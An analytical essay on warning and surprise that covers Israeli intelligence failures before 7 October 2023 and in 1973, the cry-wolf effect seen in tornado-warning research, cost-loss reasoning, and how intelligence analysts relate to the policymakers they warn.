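On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied fighters killed nearly 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostage. The Israeli army's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that it had wrongly assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large-scale war nor preparing for one, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officers thought better living conditions in Gaza would reduce the group's motivation to fight. They also expected ample warning if Hamas changed its mind, as SBS's *'Complete failure'*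 reports. Zeira had promised the army much the same thing 50 years earlier.

Aman obtained an early, more conceptual version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. The plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall", described a mass above-ground assault to overrun the army's Gaza Division and nearby bases and communities. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* recounts testimony that most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build, not as something it was about to do. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. A Southern Command document of about 60 pages from that November had one page on a large above-ground attack, which it described as a "raid".

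Some officers did take the plan seriously. According to *From security chiefs to Arab leaders* (Fox, 2026), participants at a secret General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022 received orders to prepare for war on the basis of the plan, but nothing came of the orders. Nobody told Herzi Halevi about the plan when he became chief of staff in January 2023, and he learned of it only after the war had begun. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one. Knowing that Hamas had been developing the plan for at least four years might have changed their minds.

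In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed Jericho Wall. After further warnings from the officer, whom Israeli media call "V.", the Gaza Division reportedly prepared a document about a possible large-scale invasion in which Hamas would try to take up to 250 hostages. Shortly before the attack V. emailed senior intelligence officers again. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the American Institute for Defense Analyses, quote this email ("It is no longer a plan only on paper") and a lieutenant colonel's response to V.'s warnings ("It sounds imaginary to me").

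The soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, reported Hamas fighters rehearsing kidnappings and attacks on army positions, and digging holes and planting explosives near the fence. Officers treated these reports as signs of ordinary militant activity. Hanauer and Connell think Aman's rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women. The low rank of those who gave the warnings probably mattered, but it cannot explain why senior officers who had read the plan themselves also discounted it.

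### The night of 6–7 October

The army's investigators found that at least five warning signs reached Aman and Southern Command during the evening and night before the attack. They included the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officers found a plausible innocent explanation for each sign, usually that similar things had happened before. The officers also thought Hamas might be on alert because of a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting about assassinating its leaders.

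Yaron Finkelman, one of the officers involved, had foreseen this mistake. He had led the July 2022 meeting and had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its attack as an exercise or if Israel wrongly thought Hamas was bracing for an Israeli strike. By October 2023 he headed Southern Command. Fox reports that he brought up both possibilities again in a telephone conference at 3 a.m. Neither he nor Halevi raised the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, and 157 of those soldiers died that day.

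At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet, the internal security service, told other agencies that the phones and other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". But its agents had discounted the 45 SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). That would be a sound reason if the earlier activation had been harmless, but Fox reports that Hamas had planned the same attack for the autumn of 2022 and then postponed it. If the 2022 SIM cards were part of those preparations, the comparison should have increased the agents' concern. Neither Michigan Public nor Fox draws this connection, and Ynetnews puts Hamas's earlier near-attempts in the spring rather than the autumn.

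Commanders also wanted to protect their sources, and feared that visibly putting troops on alert would show Hamas that Israel was listening. The investigators concluded that the army could have improved readiness without exposing them. They found a "rigid mindset" but no negligence, and thought that a single authority with all the signs in front of it would probably have issued an alert. That night, the signs were spread among different officers. The air force commander received no briefing, and the head of Aman knew of the signs but did not join the discussion.

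The investigators also listed reassuring signs, such as an unusually quiet border on 6 October, so counting only the warning signs would exaggerate how clear the picture was. Even so, the commanders could have woken the soldiers on the border without believing that an invasion was likely.

### Handel's risk paradox

Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, drew a paradox from the 1973 war: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems", and so the less risky it becomes. A very bold plan would probably fail against an alert defender, but the defender may not be alert if the plan's boldness leads them to dismiss the warnings.

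Suppose an attack plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time with surprise and 5 per cent of the time without it. If the chance of surprise is 30 per cent, the plan succeeds about 25 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.05). If the defender's disbelief raises that chance to 80 per cent, the plan succeeds 57 per cent of the time. A bolder plan is not always safer for the attacker, because the benefit depends on how much the boldness increases the defender's disbelief.

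Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, argues that the paradox explains the surprise of 2023. Israeli officers judged Jericho Wall by whether Hamas could fight its way through an alert army. They were right that it could not, but they did not ask what Hamas could do if the army was not ready. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. On October 7, about 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the army figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

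Israeli officials took smaller attacks more seriously, which supports Wirtz. In a travel advisory on 31 August 2023, Israel's National Security Council warned that Hamas had a growing motive to kidnap people inside Israel. But the paradox doesn't explain why, on the night before the attack, commanders did not put the division on alert even for a raid by a few dozen men, which was within Southern Command's own scenario. The belief that Hamas did not want a fight explains this better, because it applied to attacks of any size.

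"Less risky" can also only mean less likely to fail on the day. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who turned the idea into a detailed plan, reportedly opposed carrying it out because Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Israeli analysts who thought such an attack would be ruinous for Hamas agreed with the man who had planned it, but they wrongly inferred that Hamas's leaders would be deterred. It is hard to know how often the paradox holds, because bold plans that defenders dismissed and attackers then abandoned leave little evidence.

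### Other explanations for 2023

Some analysts put more weight on poor intelligence collection. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and had a policy of not tracking lower-ranking commanders. It had reportedly stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack. Hamas used only couriers and secure landlines for its planning, while its members used channels they knew Israel could hear to talk about avoiding a new conflict.

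These gaps help to explain why Israel did not know the date or learn that Hamas's leaders had decided to attack, but not why it lacked precautions against a plan it already had. An expert committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's investigations, concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. According to Israel National News, the committee believed that professional analysis of the information already in hand could have led to an alert and a significant response. Hanauer and Connell go further and write that Aman had tactical warning. They are partly right, since Jericho Wall gave a method and a place. But without a date, the army would have had to keep more troops on the border for months, which is harder to sustain than a single night's alert.

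Israel's leaders also ranked Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas, and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. This was partly reasonable, because Hezbollah was much stronger than Hamas. But the ranking also partly resulted from the belief that Hamas was deterred, so it is not an explanation fully separate from that belief. Competing priorities also cannot explain the decisions made the night before the attack, when raising the alert would have taken few resources from elsewhere.

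Trust in the border fence was a separate settled belief, about what Hamas could do rather than what it wanted. Days before the attack, according to Wirtz, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in a few places at most. This confidence made V.'s warning easier to dismiss. It also meant that a mistake about Hamas's intentions would do far more harm, because few troops stood behind the fence.

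Relations between the government and the security services were bad throughout 2023, when the government's plan to weaken the courts set off mass protests. Senior officers warned that the turmoil was undermining deterrence. The Turgeman committee found that the army did not change its own readiness or deployment in response, which suggests that the politicians' refusal to listen was not the main problem. Poor relations may still have kept information from moving between the two sides, but the army's investigators did not examine that.

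### What the inquiries have left open

The army's investigations ran to 77 reports, but the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself, as Shoval (2025) points out in *The verdict is clear*. The Turgeman committee judged some of the 25 inquiries it reviewed unsatisfactory, and found that the army had not properly investigated its handling of Jericho Wall. The army then gave that task to the retired general Roni Numa and asked for conclusions within two months, but he was still at work in July 2026. None of these bodies had a mandate to examine the political leadership.

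Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu long opposed an independent state commission. In July 2026 his coalition passed the first reading of a bill to create a six-member committee instead (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). After elections in October, the new parliament, the Knesset, voted 65 to 50 on 25 November to give preliminary approval to a bill for a five-member state commission, which would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill needs three more readings to become law, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). Its sponsor belongs to the party of Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when Aman obtained the first version of the plan in 2018, so a thorough commission would have to examine Eisenkot's decisions too.

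The main open question is what information reached the prime minister. Ynetnews reports that information about the plan first came to Netanyahu's attention in 2018. Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitz (2026), in a Hebrew investigation for the news site ynet, dispute the 55-page account of the events that Netanyahu published in February 2026. They say that Jericho Wall did reach him and that the Mossad had judged that Hamas was not deterred. Haaretz reported in September that, about a week and a half before the attack, the president of the United Arab Emirates had warned Netanyahu that Hamas was planning a major operation. Netanyahu did not mention such a warning to the security chiefs at a briefing on 1 October 2023, according to minutes reported by the New York Times and summarised in Ynetnews' *Netanyahu kept UAE Oct. 7 warning from security chiefs* (2026). His office denies that he received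 one.

Settling these disputes will require a body that can question ministers, officers and intelligence officials under oath and compare their records. The army's failure was Type B, since officers read the plan and V.'s warnings and did not act. The body's findings would also help classify the failure at the political level. That failure was largely Type A if the plan never reached Netanyahu, but Type B if it did or if the Emirati president gave the reported warning.

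## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

On the night before the Hamas attack, Israeli officers discounted the newly activated SIM cards partly because they had seen the same thing a year earlier and no attack had followed. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, and the cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because of earlier false alarms. When a danger is rare, even good forecasters will raise mostly false alarms, so the strength of the effect matters a great deal.

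### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose the risk of an attack is 1 per cent in any month. A warning service detects 90 per cent of coming attacks, but also raises the alarm in 5 per cent of months when no attack is coming. Over 10,000 months, there would be 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet months. The service would warn of 90 of the attacks and raise 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, would be true.

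Most alarms are false mainly because there are so many quiet months in which the service can raise one by mistake. Even if the service detected every attack, the share of true alarms would rise only to 17 per cent. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, the service would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

The service would raise an alarm every 17 months on average, but a true one only about every nine years. A leader in office for four years would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of never hearing a true alarm.

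### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

The cost-loss rule is to act when the probability of the event times the loss that acting would avert exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose that acting costs 1 unit and averts 16 of the 20 units of damage an attack would do. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. After an alarm from the service, the chance is 15 per cent, so the leader should act, even though more than five in six alarms are false. Acting on all 585 alarms would cost 585 units and avert 1,440 units of damage. In a month without an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 0.1 per cent, so acting would not be worthwhile.

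A warning system can therefore be good and worth heeding even if a high share of its alarms are false. But this calculation assumes that a false alarm doesn't make people less willing to respond to the next one.

A stricter service might detect only 60 per cent of attacks but have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Over 10,000 months it would raise 60 true alarms and 99 false ones, for a net saving of 801 units. The more sensitive service saves 855, so it is better if everyone responds to both. But if its extra false alarms led people to ignore just one in ten of its warnings, its saving would fall to about 770 and the stricter service would be better. The numbers are invented, but real forecasters also have to decide how sure to be before they warn, and even a modest cry-wolf effect could change which threshold is better.

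### Three reasons people stop responding

People use "crying wolf" for at least three different problems. One is that a warner is unreliable and people have learned this from experience. Suppose people initially think a service's monthly false-positive rate is equally likely to be 5 or 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be true, and under the cost-loss rule above people should ignore them. Three false alarms in one year would make the higher rate about 14 times as likely as the lower one. Three over four years would make the lower rate thousands of times as likely as the higher one. People who remember the alarms but forget the quiet months between them cannot tell an unreliable warner from a reliable one.

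Fatigue is a different problem, in which people respond less even though their opinion of the warner's accuracy has not changed. They may have stopped noticing a siren they hear every few weeks. Publishing the warner's record would help people who have misjudged it but would do little for people who are no longer paying attention.

People may also believe an alarm but be unwilling or unable to spend the time or money to respond again. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Warnings then covered whole counties. Warning only the area near the storm reduces that time without requiring forecasters to be more certain before they warn.

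### Evidence from tornado warnings

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory and published the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again, and they showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Weaker fear may not mean less protective action, though, and volunteers in a laboratory have little to protect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing that draws on Breznitz, concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

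Tornadoes in the United States offer a better test, because about three-quarters of warnings are false alarms and this share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, after allowing for the strength of the tornado, the length of the warning and how often tornadoes struck the area. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues summarise the result in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), saying that a high ratio makes casualties 29 to 40 per cent more likely.

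Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people took shelter, so their evidence for a cry-wolf effect is indirect. Places where forecasters struggle to identify tornadoes may also be more dangerous for other reasons. Even so, forecasters have since moved in the direction the finding suggests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now use a higher threshold for warnings, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

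Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 severe weather events, within weeks of each event. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over the previous three years. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds that a person took any protective action by about 18 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 per cent.

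People's beliefs about false alarms did not predict their behaviour. Almost 65 per cent of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings. If the cry-wolf effect is real, it looks more like fatigue than a deliberate judgement that forecasters are unreliable.

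The finding is fragile, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about it. Only 11 per cent of the people they tried to reach responded. The false alarm ratio varied only between the places where the 17 events happened, so the effective sample for this question was much smaller than the 804 respondents. The result could have come from a few counties with high ratios where people had some other reason for not sheltering.

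Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. Respondents estimated the local false alarm ratio for tornado warnings at 39 per cent on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. A county's real ratio did not correlate with what its residents believed, and Trainor and colleagues had found only a very weak correlation. Unlike in that study, the real ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

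Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The margins of error implied by Lim and colleagues' figures suggest that a ratio ten points higher could have reduced the odds of acting by about 6 per cent at most, whereas Trainor and colleagues found a reduction of 18 per cent. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular event a few weeks earlier, whereas Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past warning, which they may have remembered because they acted on it. That could also explain why people who had acted remembered more false alarms. The surveys were also at least six years apart, and in that time many Americans began to receive warnings on their mobile phones.

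Both studies measure false alarms by county, which may not match what a person experiences. If a tornado touches down at one end of a county, the warning counts as correct, but a family at the other end sees nothing. People also mean different things by "false alarm". In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41 per cent described it as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, while 35 per cent described it as a warning without good cause. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm about a tornado.

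Lim and colleagues asked people how they would respond after a false alarm, and 58 per cent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. About 44 per cent said they would be more critical of future warnings. People also reported feeling relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and no more anger than during the warning itself. These answers do not suggest that the public resents being warned, although people's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence of what they will do.

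Missed events can also damage trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more of either error trusted the US National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust had a weaker intention to respond to warnings. Forecasters who raise their threshold for issuing warnings to protect their credibility will lose some of it when a tornado arrives without one.

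On this evidence, false alarms may reduce the response to tornado warnings by an uncertain amount, but they do not make people stop responding altogether. The same may not hold for warnings of war or famine. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour and costs little. Mobilising an army costs far more, so governments have a stronger reason than householders to become reluctant to respond after false alarms.

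### Stating the odds

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether it helps more to cut false alarms or to tell people how likely the event is. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account of the experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads brought a $5,000 penalty, so under the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 per cent.

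A computer aid advised most of the students. The researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salt, and also told some students the probability of a freeze. They judged each decision by its expected cost given that probability, so luck with the weather did not affect the scores.

| Chance of a freeze at which the aid recommended salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Average expected cost per night, advice only | Average expected cost per night, advice and probability |
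|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

When the aid recommended salt at a 10 per cent chance, it gave so many false alarms that students did no better than a comparison group with no aid. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to the quality of students' decisions, their trust in the forecasts or how closely they followed the advice. With the threshold at 20 per cent, telling students the probability as well saved about $59 a night, nearly half of the roughly $130 that perfect decisions would have saved.

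An earlier version of the experiment shows how hard it is to follow the cost-loss rule without knowing the odds. The aid gave the economically best advice, but nearly 60 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students abandoned it after three nights on average. Explaining how the aid worked, and that following its advice would leave them better off in the long run, made no difference.

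Bolton and Katok (2017), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, reached similar results with a different laboratory game. People were more likely to take the precaution when the forecast gave a probability than when it gave only an instruction to act, because an instruction alone suggests a certainty that false alarms soon disprove. Giving both the probability and the instruction kept most of the benefits of each. As in the salting experiment, the study found little evidence that explaining how the advice worked could replace stating the odds.

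Unlikely events are an important exception. LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was between about 17 and 23 per cent, high enough to justify salting in that version of the game, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. People may think a probability like 17 per cent is too small to act on. This would be a bigger problem for disasters so severe that precautions are justified at a probability of 1 or 2 per cent. The experiments cannot show how people treat a warner who is usually right, because more than half of the aid's recommendations were false alarms at every threshold. The participants were also students with a few dollars at stake.

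### The Israeli alert of spring 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. Dayan, the defence minister, and Elazar, the chief of staff, began preparing the army for war under an alert called Blue-White. Zeira, the head of Aman, Israel's military intelligence, disagreed, arguing that the Arab states knew they were not ready. No attack came, and according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and from then on neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses.

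The alert took money and effort, but it did more harm by shifting authority towards the man who had dismissed the warning. His one correct prediction of peace was weak evidence of good judgement. In the worked example above, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 85 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

Zeira may also have been right for the wrong reason. QOSHE reports that President Sadat intended to attack in May but agreed to wait because President Assad of Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, the warnings were right about Egypt's intentions and wrong only about the date, like Colonel Oster's early warnings to the Dutch in 1940.

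*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes much of this story. It uses Egyptian memoirs to argue that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack in the spring, and the minutes of Israeli meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent. Their preparations were for the longer term, and the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the alarm. The minutes are better evidence of what Israeli leaders thought at the time than memories are, but they cannot establish what Sadat intended.

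They also suggest that the spring produced a good strategic warning. In April, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt, which met the condition Israeli intelligence had set for an Egyptian attack. The government then directed the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer. By the time war came in October, the army was ignoring the directive.

It is therefore hard to blame the failure in October on leaders who had grown tired of alarms. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front on 5 October, the day before the war. He did not yet have the reserves, partly because Zeira's assessments had helped delay their mobilisation. The spring alert probably made those assessments harder to challenge. But Zeira had already dismissed the danger in the spring, so the false alarm reinforced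 a belief he already held.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Some Israelis thought that the attack had not come in May because Israel had prepared for it. If so, the warning worked, but anyone counting alarms would have counted it as false. Likewise, a government that acts early may stop an outbreak before most people notice it, leaving little evidence that the danger was real.

This can mislead even someone who applies the cost-loss rule correctly. Take the 585 alarms from the earlier example, of which 90 were true, and suppose that acting prevents 80 per cent of the attacks. Only 18 attacks then follow an alarm, so the service appears to be right 3 per cent of the time, which is below the 6.25 per cent at which acting is worthwhile. A leader who relied on that record would stop responding, and more attacks would then occur.

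This problem cannot show up in the tornado studies, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. It matters more for wars, epidemics and famines, where protective action can prevent the event.

Warners can also abuse the argument by claiming every false alarm as a success. Checking such a claim requires evidence of what would have happened without the response, such as the attacker's plans or the fate of a similar place that did not act. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* attempts such a check for 1973 and rejects the claim that Israel's preparations deterred an attack. QOSHE attributes the delay to Assad's request, so it does not support the claim either.

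### Over-reaction

A government that responds to every warning will sometimes do serious damage in response to a danger that was small or did not exist. Christoph Meyer argues that over-reaction can do as much harm as under-reaction. He defines over-reaction as acting against an imaginary or exaggerated threat, or against a real one that much cheaper or less risky measures could have handled. The invasion of Iraq over weapons that did not exist is an obvious example.

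After the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed European airspace, following a long-standing rule that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Air traffic fell by more than 80 per cent within three days. The closure disrupted the journeys of 10 million passengers and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly predicted that swine flu would spread widely, but it was slow to recognise and announce that the disease was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Many countries took stronger measures than they needed.

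Meyer thinks that the same habits can lead officials to overreact to some threats and underreact to others. Officials apply the lesson of the last crisis to a new one that only looks similar. Experience with a deadly bird flu made health officials too quick to fear swine flu. Many American experts became too relaxed about jihadist terrorism after the successful hunt for the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Specialised agencies also tend to consider only the risks they are responsible for managing. The aviation authorities were responsible for aircraft safety and gave little weight to the cost of grounding planes.

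Meyer's argument shows that over-reaction can be as harmful as under-reaction, but not that it usually is, because nobody knows which error is more common. The argument still counts against remedies that only make leaders more receptive to warnings, since a leader who responds to every warning may soon have no money or troops left for the next one.

Acting on a false alarm was still a sound decision if the cost-loss rule favoured it given what people knew at the time. The rule that grounded aircraft at any concentration of ash is harder to defend this way, because it left no room for weighing the cost against the risk. Cheaper, partial measures can make sense at lower probabilities. In the earlier example, full action costs 1 unit and is worth taking if the chance of attack exceeds 6.25 per cent. A precaution that costs 0.2 units and averts only 30 per cent of the loss would be worth taking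 above 3.3 per cent. European authorities adopted a graded response of this kind five days after the eruption, when they divided the airspace into three zones by concentration of ash and let flights gradually resume.

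## Intelligence analysts and the policymakers they warn

When a government applies the cost-loss rule, analysts usually estimate how likely the event is and policymakers usually judge the cost of acting. Since the 1940s, American intelligence officers have disagreed about how closely the two groups should work together.

### Kent, Kendall and the right distance from policy

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in American wartime intelligence, argued in a 1949 book that analysts need an organisation separate from the people who use their work. He thought sound judgements were hard enough to reach without worrying about what conclusion the boss wanted. Intelligence officers now call this danger politicisation, which means bending an assessment towards what its recipients want to hear. Kent believed that good management could not fix this problem, though it could fix the others that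 come with working for policy officials, such as a stream of trivial questions.

Kent still wanted analysts to seek constant guidance from policymakers, and he considered ignored intelligence useless, according to Davis in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*. He even conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. But he thought placing analysts under policymakers' command might do more harm than good. In 1946 he had resigned from the State Department after it scattered his research staff among its regional policy offices.

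Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly led Latin American analysis at what became the CIA, attacked this view in a review of the book. He complained that analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, and their job as reading it out. Kendall wanted them to tell elected leaders what the United States could change. A leader can do little with a forecast that General de Gaulle will take power in six months. Knowing which factors will decide whether he does, and how outsiders could influence them, is more useful. Kendall also objected that Kent's division of labour kept analysts from considering alternatives to current American policy, although an adversary's next move often depends on that policy.

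Davis doubts that the two men had a real debate, and thinks Kendall was more a lone critic than the leader of a faction. But the drawbacks of both approaches showed up later. In the 1960s and 1970s most CIA analysts shared Kent's fear of getting too close to policymakers. They often wrote for no particular reader and assumed that good work would attract attention by itself. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, complained that they knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to explain what it meant for American policy. Some analysts cited Kent when they resisted him.

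Kent came to think that the right distance between analysts and policymakers depended on the task. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) reconstructs his argument from notes for lectures Kent gave in the early 1970s. He thought the two were too far apart on warning. Analysts dread missing something important, so they warn too often, and policymakers know it. Policymakers are also busy, and responding to even a minor crisis in a small country might take up the time of 100 officials.

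Kent thought analysts and policymakers were sometimes too close in their views of an adversary's intentions. Once both accept an estimate, they forget how uncertain it was and have little reason to reopen it. In September 1962, analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were found, Kent asked four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had thought, and all four admitted they had believed the estimate.

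### Betts on leaders who dismiss correct estimates

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that the worst intelligence failures result mainly from the psychology of leaders, not from analysts' failure to find the relevant facts. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and Betts doubted that reorganising the agencies could prevent this.

Betts is pessimistic partly because a cure for one failure can cause another. He cites a Senate committee's finding that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to analysts' considered assessments. A rule to trust the assessments over the raw reports would have helped then. But it would have done harm before the Arab-Israeli war a year earlier, when the mistake was to dismiss the raw warning signs because the assessments made war look unlikely.

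A list of correct estimates that leaders ignored cannot prove Betts's thesis, because leaders also ignore many incorrect ones. Better evidence would be a case in which leaders rejected a warning because it was inconvenient, regardless of its merits. Two warnings about Korea in 1950 come close.

### Korea in 1950

By early 1950 the United States had in effect decided not to fight for South Korea. It had withdrawn its combat troops the year before, and in January Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive line in the Pacific that excluded South Korea. In March General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo passed on a report that North Korea would invade in June, but said they did not expect war that spring or summer. Taking the report seriously would have meant either committing to defend South Korea or openly accepting its loss. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and within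 a week President Truman had ordered American ground troops to fight there.

China gave a clearer warning in the autumn. American forces had landed behind the North Korean army in September, and the American government had widened its aim from restoring the border at the 38th parallel to unifying the country. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials distrusted the ambassador because they thought he was too friendly to Beijing, and they thought the threat was a bluff. Their troops crossed within days. Chinese forces first attacked in late October, and by the end of the year they had driven the United Nations army out of North Korea.

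Zhou's message was the kind of forecast Kendall wanted, because it told American leaders which of their own decisions would bring China into the war. Accepting it would have meant giving up on unifying Korea just when success seemed near. The case only partly fits Betts's thesis, because leaders were not overruling their analysts. On 12 October the CIA also judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable that year. Analysts and leaders shared a mistaken belief, as they later did over Cuba.

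Some distrust was reasonable, since a bluffing government would have sent the same message. MacArthur's decision to resume the advance in late November is harder to defend, because his troops had already fought Chinese units and taken Chinese prisoners.

### Whose job it is to persuade

Kent held that a warning is complete only when the recipient hears it, believes it and acts on it. By acting he meant little more than calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. On this view, the warner's job is unfinished until the leader believes the warning. Proctor (2024) likewise includes persuading decision-makers among the defining features of warning. Kissinger reportedly complained that he had been warned but not convinced, which also puts the burden of persuasion on the warner. Grønning and Stenslie limit that burden by counting an informed decision not to act as a response.

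Kissinger's own record shows why there should be a limit. In 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau put the chance of major hostilities in the Middle East within six months at better than even. The department's regional specialists disagreed. Documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Kissinger felt no alarm because the Israelis kept assuring him there was no danger. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also warned of war that June, but Kissinger told nobody at the State Department, so the analysts who failed to convince him did not have this evidence.

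Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, offer a more detailed account of persuasion. They divide the content of warnings into three kinds of claim:

- knowledge claims, about what is likely to happen;
- relevance claims, about why it matters to the recipient;
- action claims, about what the recipient could do.

A leader may accept that a war is coming but doubt that it matters, or agree that it matters but see nothing useful to do. Meyer and colleagues therefore want to judge a warning by whether it won attention or changed minds, as well as by whether it led to effective prevention. They also expect its success to depend on who gives it, since an intelligence analyst and a campaigning charity have different relationships with a minister. Meyer criticises accounts that blame a lack of political will, but in King's College London's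 *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) he argues that the public can hold leaders to account for rejecting claims from trustworthy sources.

The three claims help show how far a warner should go. Kent noticed that policymakers rarely respond to a hint, and that the surest way to jolt them is to claim more than the evidence supports. He rejected that tactic: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." His objection applies mainly to knowledge claims. An analyst can explain why a threat matters and what responses are available without exaggerating how likely it is. Policymakers can be expected to ask questions and share what they know.

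### Words of probability

A policymaker may also believe an analyst and still misunderstand how likely the danger is. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that in 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance of attack.

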